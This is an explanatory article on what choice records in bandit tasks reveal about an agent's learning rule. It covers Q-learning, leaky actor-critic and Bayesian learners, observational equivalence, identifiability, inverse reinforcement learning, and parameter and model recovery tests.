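# Recovering reinforcement-learning agents from their behaviour in bandit tasks: what choices reveal about the learning rule and what they leave undetermined

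## Bandit tasks, learning agents and what it means to recover one

A bandit task tests how an agent learns from reward. The agent, which may be a person, a mouse or a computer program, repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option pays off with a probability the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the outcome of the option it chose. Researchers call the options "arms", after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the task to study how people and animals learn. In computer science, it is among the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error to get more reward.

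Recovering an agent from its behaviour means inferring its learning rule, the equation by which it updates its internal variables after each trial, from a record of its choices and rewards. Nobody can check the answer against a living subject's true rule, so much of the research uses artificial agents instead. The researcher writes a program, called the generator, that learns by a known rule. The generator plays the bandit, and the researcher checks how much of the rule an analysis recovers from the choices and rewards alone.

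Two generators, Q-learning and the leaky actor-critic, come up repeatedly. *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, 2023) uses both to test a method for discovering models from behaviour, and *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test an automated designer of bandit experiments. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) compares versions of each as models of how mice choose.

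### Three versions of the task

The usual bandit task has two arms, left and right, and each choice gives a reward of either 1 or 0. In the fixed version, each arm's reward probability stays constant. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses an example with 1,000 trials in which one arm gives a reward 20% of the time and the other 80%. An agent that learns at all will soon settle on the better arm, and after that its choices are much alike and provide little information about how it learns.

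Reversals avoid this problem. In one condition of Sugawara and Katahira's (2021) *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, one option gave a reward 83% of the time and the other 17%, and these probabilities swapped after twelve trials. The subject then had to unlearn a preference, and the speed of unlearning is informative. In other reversal tasks, the swap comes at unpredictable moments.

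In a drifting bandit, each arm's reward probability keeps changing, independently of the others. The mice in *Touchscreen Response Precision Is Sensitive to the Explore/Exploit Trade-off* (2025) performed a version in which, on every trial, each arm's reward probability had a 10% chance of moving up or down by 10%, within limits of 20% and 90%. They therefore had to keep learning throughout the task.

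### Q-learning

A Q-learning agent keeps one number for each arm, its value Q, which is a running average of what the arm has paid lately. After each choice the agent updates the value of the arm it chose:

new Q(chosen) = Q(chosen) + α × (r − Q(chosen))

Here r is the reward, 1 or 0, and the term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the actual and expected reward. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of this error the agent adds to the chosen arm's value on each trial. The other arm's value does not change.

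To turn values into choices, the agent uses a rule called softmax. With two arms it comes to this:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [Q(left) − Q(right)]))

The inverse temperature β sets how strictly the agent's choices follow its Q-values. At β = 0 the agent picks each arm with equal probability, and at very large β it nearly always takes the arm with the higher value. The parameters α and β stay fixed for the whole session. The two Q-values change from trial to trial and hold the agent's memory of past outcomes. They are latent variables because the experimenter never observes them.

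Suppose α = 0.2, β = 5 and both values start at 0, so the agent is equally likely to go left or right on the first trial. If it goes left and is rewarded, Q(left) rises to 0.2, the difference between the values times β is 1, and the chance of going left again is 73%. On the second trial it goes left and gets nothing, so Q(left) falls to 0.16 and the chance of left to 69%. On the third trial it goes right and is rewarded, so Q(right) rises to 0.2, slightly above Q(left), and the chance of left on the fourth trial is 45%.

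A computational graph shows which inputs and latent variables affect which others. The graph for Q-learning has two inputs, the previous choice and the previous reward. Arrows run from each input to both Q(left) and Q(right), and from each Q-value to the next choice. Each Q-value also depends on its own previous value. No arrow connects the two Q-values, because the agent updates each one without using the other.

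### The leaky actor-critic

The actor-critic splits the work differently. One part, the critic, tracks how much reward has been coming in overall, whichever arm it came from:

new V = V + αc × (r − V)

The other part, the actor, holds a preference θ for each arm. Preferences move with the reward minus the critic's current estimate, and they decay a little on every trial, which is the leak:

new θ(chosen) = (1 − αf) × θ(chosen) + αa × (r − V) × (1 − P(chosen))

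new θ(unchosen) = (1 − αf) × θ(unchosen) − αa × (r − V) × P(unchosen)

The agent applies a softmax to its preferences to get the choice probabilities. With only two arms, 1 − P(chosen) equals P(unchosen), so the two preferences change by equal and opposite amounts. If both start at zero, each remains the negative of the other, and, as Miller and colleagues point out, a single variable Θ = θ(left) − θ(right) can replace them.

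This agent also has two latent variables, but they are connected differently in the graph. The critic receives an arrow from the reward but not from the choice. The actor receives arrows from the choice, the reward and the critic. Only the actor has an arrow to the next choice.

It is instructive to run the actor-critic through the same three trials. With the settings that both groups used (αc = 0.3, αa = 1, αf = 0.05) and everything starting at zero, the probabilities come out like this:

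| Trial | P(left), Q-learning | P(left), actor-critic | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | left | 1 |
| 2 | 73% | 73% | left | 0 |
| 3 | 69% | 69% | right | 1 |
| 4 | 45% | 42% | | |

Over this stretch, an observer could hardly tell these two quite different mechanisms apart, but they diverge in other circumstances. When both arms have been yielding frequent rewards, the critic's estimate V is close to 1, so another reward on the left barely changes the actor's preferences. A Q-learner that hasn't chosen the left arm for a while would still raise that arm's value as much as before. When rewards have dried up and V is near 0, an unrewarded choice changes the actor's preferences only through the 5% leak, whereas a Q-learner with α = 0.2 lowers the chosen arm's value by a fifth.

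### Three common additions

Plain Q-learning rarely describes a person's or an animal's choices well, so modellers usually add to it. One addition is forgetting, in which the value of the unchosen arm fades. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) fits versions of this to animals' choices. In one, the agent multiplies the unchosen value by a constant between 0 and 1 on each trial; in another, the value drifts back towards one half. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a "forgetting Q-learning" model in which the unchosen value fades at the learning rate, with no separate forgetting constant.

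Perseveration is a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of the reward they brought. Sugawara and Katahira model it with a choice trace for each arm, which moves towards 1 when the agent picks the arm and towards 0 when it doesn't. The difference between the two traces, multiplied by a weight φ, enters the softmax alongside the values. A second parameter sets how far back the trace reaches, from just the last choice to a long run of them.

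An agent may also learn at different speeds from good and bad outcomes, using one learning rate for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones. If these rates are 0.5 and 0.2, a reward raises a value of 0.5 to 0.75, while a miss lowers it only to 0.4. Such an agent is slow to give up on an arm that used to give rewards, so it often repeats its choices, which can look very much like perseveration.

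### Fitting a model to choices

To fit a model, the experimenter feeds it the recorded choices and rewards and notes the probability it gave to the agent's actual choice on each trial. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Because a product of many small numbers is awkward to compute, people work with the negative log likelihood (NLL), which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities. Divided by the number of trials, the NLL measures how surprising the choices were, on average, under the model. Fitting means searching for the parameters that minimise the NLL. Zhu and colleagues prove that this problem is not convex for a wide family of these models, so even with the right model an optimiser may stop at a setting that is only locally the best. Wilson and Collins advise restarting the search from many random points.

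The three trials in the table show why a good fit is not enough. The Q-learner that generated them assigned its own choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.31, for an average NLL of 0.73. Random guessing gives 0.69, so the true model does worse than chance here because the third choice was unlikely. With β held at 5, the learning rate that fits these trials best is 1, with an average NLL of 0.46. But that model gives a probability above 99% of going right on the fourth trial, when the true probability is 55%. This is overfitting. Three trials are very few, but flexible models also overfit much larger datasets.

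The remedy is held-out prediction, or fitting a model on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Miller and colleagues fitted each rat's even-numbered sessions and scored the fit on the odd-numbered ones, then did the reverse. The best possible score depends on how random the agent's choices are. Wilson and Collins note that nobody knows this limit for a living subject, but for an artificial agent it is the score of the model that generated the choices.

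The same procedure can fit a recurrent neural network (RNN) instead of equations written by a person. The RNN takes in the last choice and reward together with its own previous activity, and produces new activity and a probability for the next choice. Ji-An and colleagues stress that it has the same inputs and outputs as a hand-written model. The activities of its units serve as latent variables and its connection weights as parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the NLL is low. The network can therefore represent a great many learning rules, but it needs more data than a hand-written model and is harder to interpret. Even networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the classical models that Ji-An and colleagues compared. In larger networks, the rule is usually hard to work out from the weights. The disentangled RNN (DisRNN) of Miller and colleagues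 is meant to make this easier by penalising the network for the information it carries.

### What counts as recovery

"Recovering the agent" can mean predicting its choices, estimating its parameters, finding the graph of which variables affect which, or reproducing how its internal state evolves. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. The field has traditionally aimed to estimate parameters, while Éltető and colleagues score prediction, graph and internal state separately.

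Prediction is the easiest to measure and probably the weakest evidence of mechanism. Wilson and Collins describe a simulation by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues in which a type of Q-learning agent played a reversal task. A model that merely repeats past choices fitted the data better than one that stays after a win and switches after a loss. The repeating model does not use reward, so when the researchers ran it on the task by itself, it could not adapt to the reversal. It had fitted well because learners repeat their choices, and it predicted each choice from the earlier ones in the data.

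Parameter estimates can be interpreted only relative to a model, and fitting the wrong model still produces estimates. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, fitted incomplete reinforcement-learning models to simulated data and found that a model could pass the standard tests of fit while its parameter estimates were biased. An estimated learning rate may be precise and consistent between halves of the data without describing anything in the agent.

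A fitted model can have the right graph without having the right parameter values. Éltető and colleagues count a recovery as successful when the fitted model's graph matches the generator's arrow for arrow, whatever the variables are called. All plain Q-learners share one graph, whether their learning rate is 0.05 or 0.8. Adding forgetting or a second learning rate doesn't change the graph either, because choice and reward already feed into both values. Perseveration does change it when the trace outlasts a single trial, since that needs a new latent variable driven by choice alone.

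To reproduce the generator's internal state, a fitted model must match its whole trajectory, but it need not use the same units. Miller and colleagues recovered two variables that followed the Q-values closely but were centred on 0 instead of 0.5. Éltető and colleagues require a translation between the two sets of states. If the two systems start in matching states and are given the same choices and rewards, they must stay matched. Éltető and colleagues train small neural networks to translate between the states and measure the error in both directions.

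An agent with the wrong graph can still get a perfect score on that test. For example, an agent could store the sum and the difference of the two Q-values instead of the values themselves. Each pair can be computed exactly from the other, and the two agents' states always correspond. But the new agent needs both the sum and the difference to update either one, so its graph has arrows between the latent variables where Q-learning has none, and only the difference feeds the choice. Both agents give the same choice probabilities after every possible history, which makes them observationally equivalent, so no amount of choice data can show which of them produced the record.

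## What choice data can determine in principle

The agent that stores a sum and a difference is one instance of a general limit. An experimenter who could reset an agent to its starting state and rerun it as often as they liked could measure how often it goes left next after any history of choices and rewards. These measurements form a map from histories to choice probabilities, and choice data can never provide more than this map. The probability of a whole session is the product of the agent's choice probabilities, which the map gives, and the task's reward probabilities, which don't depend on the agent's internals. Every session is therefore equally probable for two agents that share the map, whether the arms are fixed, reversing or drifting, and even if the experimenter adjusts the payoffs in response to the choices.

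The map from histories to choices can be complicated. Each trial of a two-armed bandit can go four ways (two choices, two outcomes), so there are about a million possible histories of ten trials. Nicoletti and Celani (2026) point out in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* that a machine with finitely many internal states can copy any agent over a limited stretch if it has enough states, but the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the stretch. Sometimes a few states are enough. They built an artificial agent that chose between actions A and B, received a digit after each choice and added it to a running total. After a random first choice, it took A if the total was even and B if it was odd. From 50 simulated sequences of 100 steps, their method found a three-state machine that reproduces this behaviour exactly, for sequences of any length. One state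 handles the first choice, one always takes A, one always takes B, and an odd digit moves the machine between the last two. This machine reproduces the agent's choices without keeping a running total, so it is not the agent's mechanism.

### Three learners with one equation

Similar ties occur among the models that psychologists fit to bandit data. In the forgetting Q-learning of Zhu and colleagues, both values change on every trial. After a left choice the updates are:

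new Q(left) = (1 − α) × Q(left) + α × r

new Q(right) = (1 − α) × Q(right)

After a right choice they swap. Softmax uses only the difference between the values multiplied by β, so let D = β × [Q(left) − Q(right)]. This is the choice logit, the logarithm of the odds of going left. Subtracting one update from the other and multiplying by β gives:

new D = (1 − α) × D + αβ × c × r

where c is +1 for a left choice and −1 for a right choice. The separate values have dropped out. To predict this agent, an observer needs only D.

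An agent could instead have no values, only a single preference for left over right that decays by a fraction α on every trial. When an arm gives a reward, the preference moves towards that arm by a fixed amount g. This agent never estimates an arm's expected reward or computes a prediction error, but if g equals αβ, its preference follows the same equation.

Writing the equation out trial by trial gives a third description. If D starts at zero, a reward on the latest trial contributes αβ to it, and the contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − α for each trial further back. Contributions are positive for left choices and negative for right ones. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on. This is a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, here a sum over past rewarded choices. A statistician could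 fit it without assuming that the agent learns anything. Zhu and colleagues replace the requirement that the weights shrink by a constant factor with the weaker one that they never grow, which makes the fitting problem convex.

All three agents are therefore observationally equivalent, but their insides differ. The Q-learner has a quantity that the preference agent lacks, the sum of its two values, which obeys:

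new S = (1 − α) × S + α × r

If an agent keeps a running average of reward across all arms but never uses it to choose, its choices cannot reveal that average, though a recording from inside the agent might. According to Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, neural measurements distinguish two models that agree on choices exactly when the models imply different distributions of the encoded variables, given those choices. How much a researcher can learn from the recording also depends on their assumptions about how neurons encode the variables.

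### Identifiable parameters, undecided mechanism

Most studies fix a class of models, such as all forgetting Q-learners, and examine whether the choices single out one member. This is a narrower question than which agent produced the data. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) gives the usual definition, under which a model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of choices. This property is called structural identifiability, and it assumes unlimited, noise-free data.

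The choice probabilities of a forgetting Q-learner determine both α and β. If its values start at zero and a choice of the left arm is rewarded, D, the log-odds of choosing left, equals αβ. If the next choice, of either arm, goes unrewarded, D falls to (1 − α)αβ. Dividing the second value of D by the first gives 1 − α, and dividing the first by α then gives β. For example, if the probability of choosing left is 73.1% after the reward and 69.0% after the unrewarded choice, the log-odds are 1 and 0.8, so α is 0.2 and β is 5.

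The same two probabilities also determine the leak and step size of the preference agent. An experimenter can therefore know that a parameter is exactly 0.2 without knowing whether it is a Q-learner's learning rate or the preference agent's leak. In a paper, "identifiable" usually means only that the parameter's value can be determined.

Practical identifiability is harder to achieve because the two probabilities differ by only four percentage points. The experimenter would need nearly a thousand repeats of each history to estimate each probability separately and see a difference of two standard errors. Fitting the model to whole sessions uses the data much more efficiently, since every trial helps estimate the same two parameters. But in a finite dataset, an error in one parameter can still offset an error in the other.

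More trials reduce sampling uncertainty, but they cannot distinguish between learning rules that predict the same choices. In *When Everyone Can Build a Model*, van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) argue that the same holds for models of biological systems. If two models make the same predictions for an experiment, repeating it gives a sharper picture of what the system does but no reason to prefer either model. They add that a bad fit is strong evidence against a mechanism, at least if its auxiliary assumptions hold.

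### A history that breaks a tie

Ordinary Q-learning, which leaves the unchosen arm's value unchanged, is not equivalent to the forgetting version. Suppose an agent with α = 0.2, β = 5 and both values starting at zero is rewarded once for choosing left, then repeatedly chooses right without reward. The right arm's value stays at zero under both rules. The left arm's value stays at 0.2 under ordinary Q-learning, but shrinks by a fifth on each later trial under the forgetting rule.

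| Unrewarded right choices after one reward on the left | P(left), ordinary Q-learning | P(left), forgetting Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% |
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 53% |

After ten such trials the two agents are 20 points apart. But neither would often produce this history if it chose freely. After the reward on the left, the forgetting agent would choose right ten times in a row about once in 13,000 attempts, and the ordinary agent about once in 500,000. An experimenter could produce the history by offering only the right arm on those trials, assuming the agent learns from a forced choice as it does from a free one.

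Two models may fit a dataset equally well because they are observationally equivalent, in which case no bandit experiment can separate them. Or the agent may have produced few of the histories on which they differ, and another experiment could separate them. The fit alone doesn't show which is true. Finding out takes either a derivation like the one above or a search for a history on which the models disagree.

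### The graph depends on the coordinates

The forgetting agent and the preference agent differ in how many variables they hold. Two agents may also hold the same information and arrange it differently, as the sum-and-difference version of Q-learning does. Call the sum of the two Q-values S and their difference Δ. The chosen arm's value is then (S + cΔ)/2, and the ordinary Q-learning update becomes:

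new S = S + α × (r − (S + cΔ)/2)

new Δ = Δ + c × α × (r − (S + cΔ)/2)

Each line contains both S and Δ, so the rewritten graph gains two cross-connections. It also loses one arrow pointing to the choice, so it has nine arrows where the original has eight. A researcher who reports the eight-arrow graph does so because they or their software selected for fewer arrows.

Preferring the sparsest model happens to give the answer most people would want for ordinary Q-learning, but not for the forgetting version. The forgetting agent's graph also has eight arrows when written with two Q-values, but only six when written with their sum and difference, since neither variable now affects the other and the sum no longer depends on the choice. The sum doesn't affect the choice either, so a method that looks for the sparsest model can drop it and return a single leaky preference with four arrows. If a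 program with two stored values generated the choices, that answer is wrong regardless of the amount of data.

The DisRNN's penalty on information is a preference of this sort, and graph recovery in ATLAS has the same ambiguity. Such a preference may well be reasonable, but it is an assumption about agents that more data of the same kind cannot correct. Van Aalst and colleagues warn that expert knowledge in general carries this risk, since a wrong constraint can rule out the true structure without any sign in the data.

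### A Bayesian learner and a prediction-error learner

In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) prove that in one simple bandit, learners that adjust an estimate by a prediction error make the same choices as learners that reason about probabilities. Psychologists often contrast these two kinds of learner.

In their symmetric task, the right button gives a reward with probability s and the left button with probability 1 − s. The value of s stays fixed within each block of 30 trials, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. Because the two probabilities sum to 1, a reward on the right and no reward on the left are the same evidence for a high s, so Ostwald and colleagues code both as x = 1 and the two opposite events as x = 0.

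The Bayesian learner holds a probability distribution over s and updates it after each trial. If this distribution starts out uniform, then after n trials, k of which had x = 1, it is a Beta distribution with mean (k + 1)/(n + 2). The learner picks the right button if this mean is above one half and the left button otherwise.

Now call the mean m and add one more observation x. The new mean is (k + 1 + x)/(n + 3), which rearranges to:

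new m = m + (x − m) / (n + 3)

That is a Rescorla–Wagner update, a prediction-error rule named after a classic model of conditioning. It has the same form as the Q-learning update, but its learning rate falls from 1/3 after the first trial to 1/4, 1/5 and so on. If it starts from 0.5, its estimate equals the Bayesian learner's mean after every history, so it makes the same decisions. Ostwald and colleagues didn't implement it as a separate model because the data could not have favoured it over the Bayesian one.

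This is again a change of coordinates. One learner stores two counts, the other stores an estimate and the number of trials so far, and each pair can be calculated from the other. This equivalence somewhat weakens the objection that Bayesian accounts require too much computation from people, since in this task a running estimate and a trial counter are enough.

In the symmetric task, both arms are equally informative about s, so a learner has no reason to try the worse one to gain information, and the width of its distribution over s never affects a choice. If the two arms had unrelated probabilities, a far-sighted Bayesian learner would sometimes sample the arm it knew less about, so the means alone would no longer determine its choice. If s could change within a block, the learner should give recent trials more weight, and the simple count would be wrong.

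The equivalence also fails if the prediction-error learner has a constant learning rate, as most fitted models do. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the Bayesian learner's estimate. If x is 1, 1 and then 0, that estimate is 3/5, so the Bayesian learner goes right. A learner with a constant rate of 0.5 moves from 0.5 to 0.75, to 0.875 and then down to 0.44, so it goes left. An experiment can therefore test whether the rate is falling or constant, but an agent's choices don't determine whether an agent with a falling rate represents probabilities.

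### Three accounts of how mice switch

The same difficulty arises with living animals. In one of the experiments behind the forgetting model that Zhu and colleagues describe, thirsty mice chose between two ports that delivered water with changing probabilities. The researchers wanted to explain when a mouse would switch ports. The mice behaved almost deterministically after some histories, but their switching looked random after others.

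The natural benchmark is an ideal observer using a hidden Markov model, which assumes that one port is currently better, that this hidden state occasionally flips, and that each outcome is evidence about that state. The mice departed from this benchmark partly because they tended to stay with a port despite evidence against it. Three models allow for this stickiness: a logistic regression on past choices and rewards, Q-learning with forgetting and a bonus for repeating the last choice, and Bayesian inference with a similar tendency to repeat. The three can be put into mathematically equivalent forms, and each described the mice's switching accurately.

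The derivation above shows why for the first two accounts. Adding a fixed bonus for the last choice to D gives the forgetting Q-learner a perseveration term, and adding the last choice as a predictor does the same for the regression. The analysis therefore supports a description of behaviour in which recent rewards influence choice but their influence fades, the mouse is biased towards repeating its last choice, and its choices are noisy. It doesn't show whether the mouse holds values, a belief about the better port or only a fading trace of reward.

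The Bayesian account is the one that a different experiment could perhaps pull away from the others. Let L be the logarithm of the odds that left is the better port, and let h be the chance of a flip before the next trial. Allowing for the flip changes L to:

log[ ((1 − h) × exp(L) + h) / (h × exp(L) + 1 − h) ]

When L is small, this is close to multiplying it by 1 − 2h, which is a leak. When L is large, the two differ. With h = 2%, the formula never returns a value above 3.9, whereas a leaky sum has no such fixed ceiling. From a value of 5, the formula gives 3.6 and the proportional leak gives 4.8. During a long winning run, an exact Bayesian observer should therefore become indifferent to further rewards sooner than an observer with a proportional leak. Data that contain few such runs cannot show this difference. Van Aalst and colleagues describe the same problem in biochemistry, where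 two rate laws that differ near saturation look alike if all the measurements come from low concentrations.

### What the agent values

In all these equations the experimenter codes r as 1 for a reward and 0 for a miss, but the agent may value the outcomes differently. If a drop of water is worth u to a mouse, all its Q-values scale by u, and dividing β by u leaves its choice probabilities exactly the same. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, states the general rule that rescaled rewards can be observationally equivalent if the noise in the choices is rescaled to match. If the estimated β is 5 for one mouse and 2.5 for another, the second may choose more randomly, or it may care half as much about water.

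Economists and computer scientists have studied a harder version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. An observer sees what an agent does in each of several situations, called states, and tries to infer its reward function, which is how much each action in each state is worth to the agent. The observer usually assumes that the agent already knows its environment and acts well in it, apart from some randomness. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions are consistent with the observed behaviour. For any numbers assigned as the long-run values of the states, exactly one reward function yields those values and makes the behaviour optimal.

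Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with an earlier proof that this is essentially the only freedom if the observer knows how the environment works and how strongly the agent discounts the future.

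*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) argues that ambiguity about the true reward is harmless when every reward function compatible with the data gives the same answer in the intended application. By that standard, we don't need to separate the mouse's β and u to predict its choices in more sessions of the same kind, but we do need to separate them to learn whether a drug reduced the animal's appetite for water or how consistently it chooses.

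Predicting behaviour under new conditions is riskier, because reward functions that fit the same choices equally well can imply different behaviour once the environment changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can always fit the behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its choice probability. Experiments in several environments can help to tell equivalent reward functions apart. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward function is identifiable up to an added constant if it drives behaviour under two different discount rates, or in two environments that differ enough.

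A bandit experiment removes much of the ambiguity because there is only one external situation, and the experimenter sets and sees every payoff. The agent's subjective utilities for a reward (u1) and a miss (u0) remain unknown. The scale problem also remains, as with the two mice, but varying the size of the reward reduces it. If some trials give one drop and others two, β cancels from the ratio of their effects, and the experimenter learns how much the second drop adds relative to the first.

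The utility of a miss is more awkward. In ordinary Q-learning, adding the same constant to u1, u0 and both starting values changes no choice, since only differences reach the softmax. In the forgetting version, unchosen values fade towards zero, so the zero point matters. The equation for D becomes:

new D = (1 − α) × D + αβ × c × [u0 + (u1 − u0) × r]

The u0 term pushes D towards the arm the agent has just chosen, whether or not the choice was rewarded. This is perseveration, with a choice trace that fades at the rate α. Choice data therefore cannot distinguish a mouse that slightly enjoys every visit to a port from one that gets nothing from an unrewarded visit but tends to repeat its choices. If misses are unpleasant, u0 is negative and the agent seems to avoid repetition. Zhu and colleagues mention that some modellers code a miss as −1 instead of 0. In the forgetting model, this doubles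 the effect of a reward and adds a tendency to switch, so a seemingly minor coding decision changes the psychological interpretation of the other parameters.

### Why an agent that explores little reveals little

Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from an agent that has finished learning. This is almost useless for a bandit, because an agent that has settled on one arm reveals only that the others are worse. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, asked what an observer can infer by watching the agent while it is still learning. In their "inverse bandit" problem, the observer knows the learning algorithm and sees the choices but not the rewards, and tries to estimate each arm's mean reward. This reverses the usual problem in this field, where the learning algorithm is what the observer tries to infer.

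One of the algorithms they study, successive elimination, samples all the arms in turn and keeps an average for each, with a margin of error that shrinks as the samples accumulate. It permanently drops an arm once that arm's average falls below the best one by twice the margin. An observer can therefore estimate how much worse the arm was from when it was dropped, without seeing any rewards. In a run of 10,000 trials with the standard margin, an arm dropped after 400 pulls was worse than the best by about 0.43, and one dropped after 1,600 pulls was worse by about 0.21.

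The accuracy of the estimate depends on how often the agent tried the arm. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm and any estimation method, the error for a suboptimal arm cannot in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the expected number of pulls, because even someone who saw the rewards would face this sampling error. With two arms, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the regret, which is the reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. An observer can therefore learn less about the rejected arm when the agent performs better. In simulations of a second algorithm with two arms, the squared error fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to regret. With four arms, the worst ones were the hardest to estimate because the agent soon stopped choosing them.

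Exploration helps only if it responds to what the agent finds. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that picks arms at random for a preset number of trials and then commits to the best one. Its choices would look the same whether the best arm was slightly or much better than the others. The observer also needs to know the algorithm in some detail. An estimate based only on how often the agent pulled each arm fails to converge, however long the record. An observer who knows the type of algorithm but not the constants in its margins can estimate the gaps only up to a common scale, much as the worth of a water drop is known only relative to β. The matching estimators cover two deterministic algorithms, and Guo and colleagues leave open the case of agents that randomise their choices, as people and softmax Q-learners do.

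The lesson also applies to learning rules, though the argument is slightly different. For a softmax agent that goes left with probability p, the information one choice carries about a parameter is p × (1 − p) times the square of the rate at which D changes with that parameter. The first factor is 0.20 at p = 73% and 0.01 at p = 99%, so for the same change in D, the more confident choice carries about a twentieth as much information. The choices of an agent that chooses entirely at random carry no information about the learning rate, because its β is zero and D doesn't change with the learning rate. The most informative trials are those on which the agent has learned something but is still undecided, and reversals produce more of them.

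## Recovery tests when the candidate models are written down in advance

Modellers cannot easily calculate beforehand how many informative trials a session will contain, because the agent's own choices determine which histories occur. They therefore write down the candidate models, simulate the planned experiment with artificial agents and analyse the simulated choices. They check whether fitting a single model returns the parameter values used in the simulation (parameter recovery) and whether model comparison picks the model that produced the data (model recovery).

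### Recovering known parameters

To test parameter recovery, the researcher simulates an agent with known parameter values, such as α = 0.3 and β = 4, playing the bandit for as many trials as the real subjects will. The researcher then fits the same model to the agent's choices and rewards, compares the estimates with the true values, and repeats this for many agents with different values. On a plot of estimates against true values, the points should lie close to the diagonal. If they sit consistently to one side, the estimates are biased. If they scatter widely, either the session holds too little information or the code has a bug, which Wilson and Collins say is fairly likely in their experience.

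The test used 1,000 simulated Q-learners, each of which played 1,000 trials of a bandit with fixed reward probabilities of 20% and 80%. The learning rates (α) were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the inverse temperatures (β) followed a long-tailed distribution that included some very high values. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values. Recovery of β was best between 1 and 10, and outside that range the estimates of α got worse too.

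High values of β are hard to recover. An agent that values the arms at 0.8 and 0.2 picks the worse one two or three times in 1,000 trials if β is 10, and practically never if β is 20 or 40. If the record contains no mistakes, no fitting method can distinguish 20 from 40. Wilson and Collins therefore advise simulating the range of values that real subjects produce, since good recovery at moderate β does not show that an estimate of 30 is reliable.

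### Learning rate against inverse temperature

Even within a sensible range, errors in two parameters can offset each other. In the forgetting Q-learner, a reward on the left raises the log-odds of going left by αβ, and this effect is then multiplied by 1 − α on each trial. A first reward therefore raises the log-odds by 0.5 both for an agent with α = 0.1 and β = 5 and for one with α = 0.05 and β = 10, but the effect fades more slowly in the second agent.

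| History, starting from no preference | P(left), α = 0.1, β = 5 | P(left), α = 0.05, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewarded left choice | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Three in a row | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Twenty in a row | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Twenty in a row, then ten unrewarded trials | 0.82 | 0.98 |

After three rewards, an experimenter would need about 10,000 repeats of the history to separate the two probabilities by two standard errors. After twenty, the log-odds are far apart, at 4.4 and 6.4, but both agents almost always go left. One goes right about once in 80 choices and the other about once in 600. The difference becomes clear during the ten misses that follow. If a session has few such stretches, a long ridge of parameter pairs fits the choices almost equally well, and along this ridge underestimates of α come with overestimates of β.

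To detect this, Wilson and Collins recommend checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with each other when the true ones did not. Rewriting the model sometimes helps. In the forgetting model, one can estimate the product αβ and the decay 1 − α instead of α and β, which adds no information but confines most of the uncertainty to the decay.

A parameter can pass the usual recovery check and still be hard to separate from another. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) simulated agents on three bandit tasks, using parameter values fitted to people. All the parameters recovered reasonably well, but in one two-armed task, the weight on the difference in value between the arms and a parameter for exploring more under uncertainty had a correlation of −0.79 across the simulated and recovered values. Some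 of this correlation may already have been present in the values used for simulation, since those also came from fits.

Noise from model fitting increases the number of subjects a study needs. In *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, Ballard and McClure (2019) considered a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between learning rate and some other variable. The standard formula gives about 85 subjects, but the researcher needs 60% more, or about 136, to make up for the noise.

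### Getting more from the same session

Response times are one source of extra information, and most experiments already record them. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the speed of a choice can provide information about the difference in value even when the choice was predictable. Ballard and McClure's method fits choices and response times together, and in simulations it recovered learning rates substantially better than fitting choices alone. It did best when it also used prior assumptions about which parameter values are likely.

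Such assumptions can also come from the other subjects. Hierarchical fitting estimates each parameter's distribution across the group along with the individual values, and pulls each individual's estimate towards the group, most strongly when their data are weak. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, measured the benefit on 100 simulated agents with separate learning rates for gains and losses. On a 160-trial bandit, hierarchical fitting raised the correlation between true and estimated values from 0.61 to 0.84 for the inverse temperature, 0.48 to 0.63 for the gain rate and 0.79 to 0.87 for the loss rate. On a 250-trial reversal task, they rose from 0.75 to 0.88, 0.65 to 0.74 and 0.76 to 0.82 respectively.

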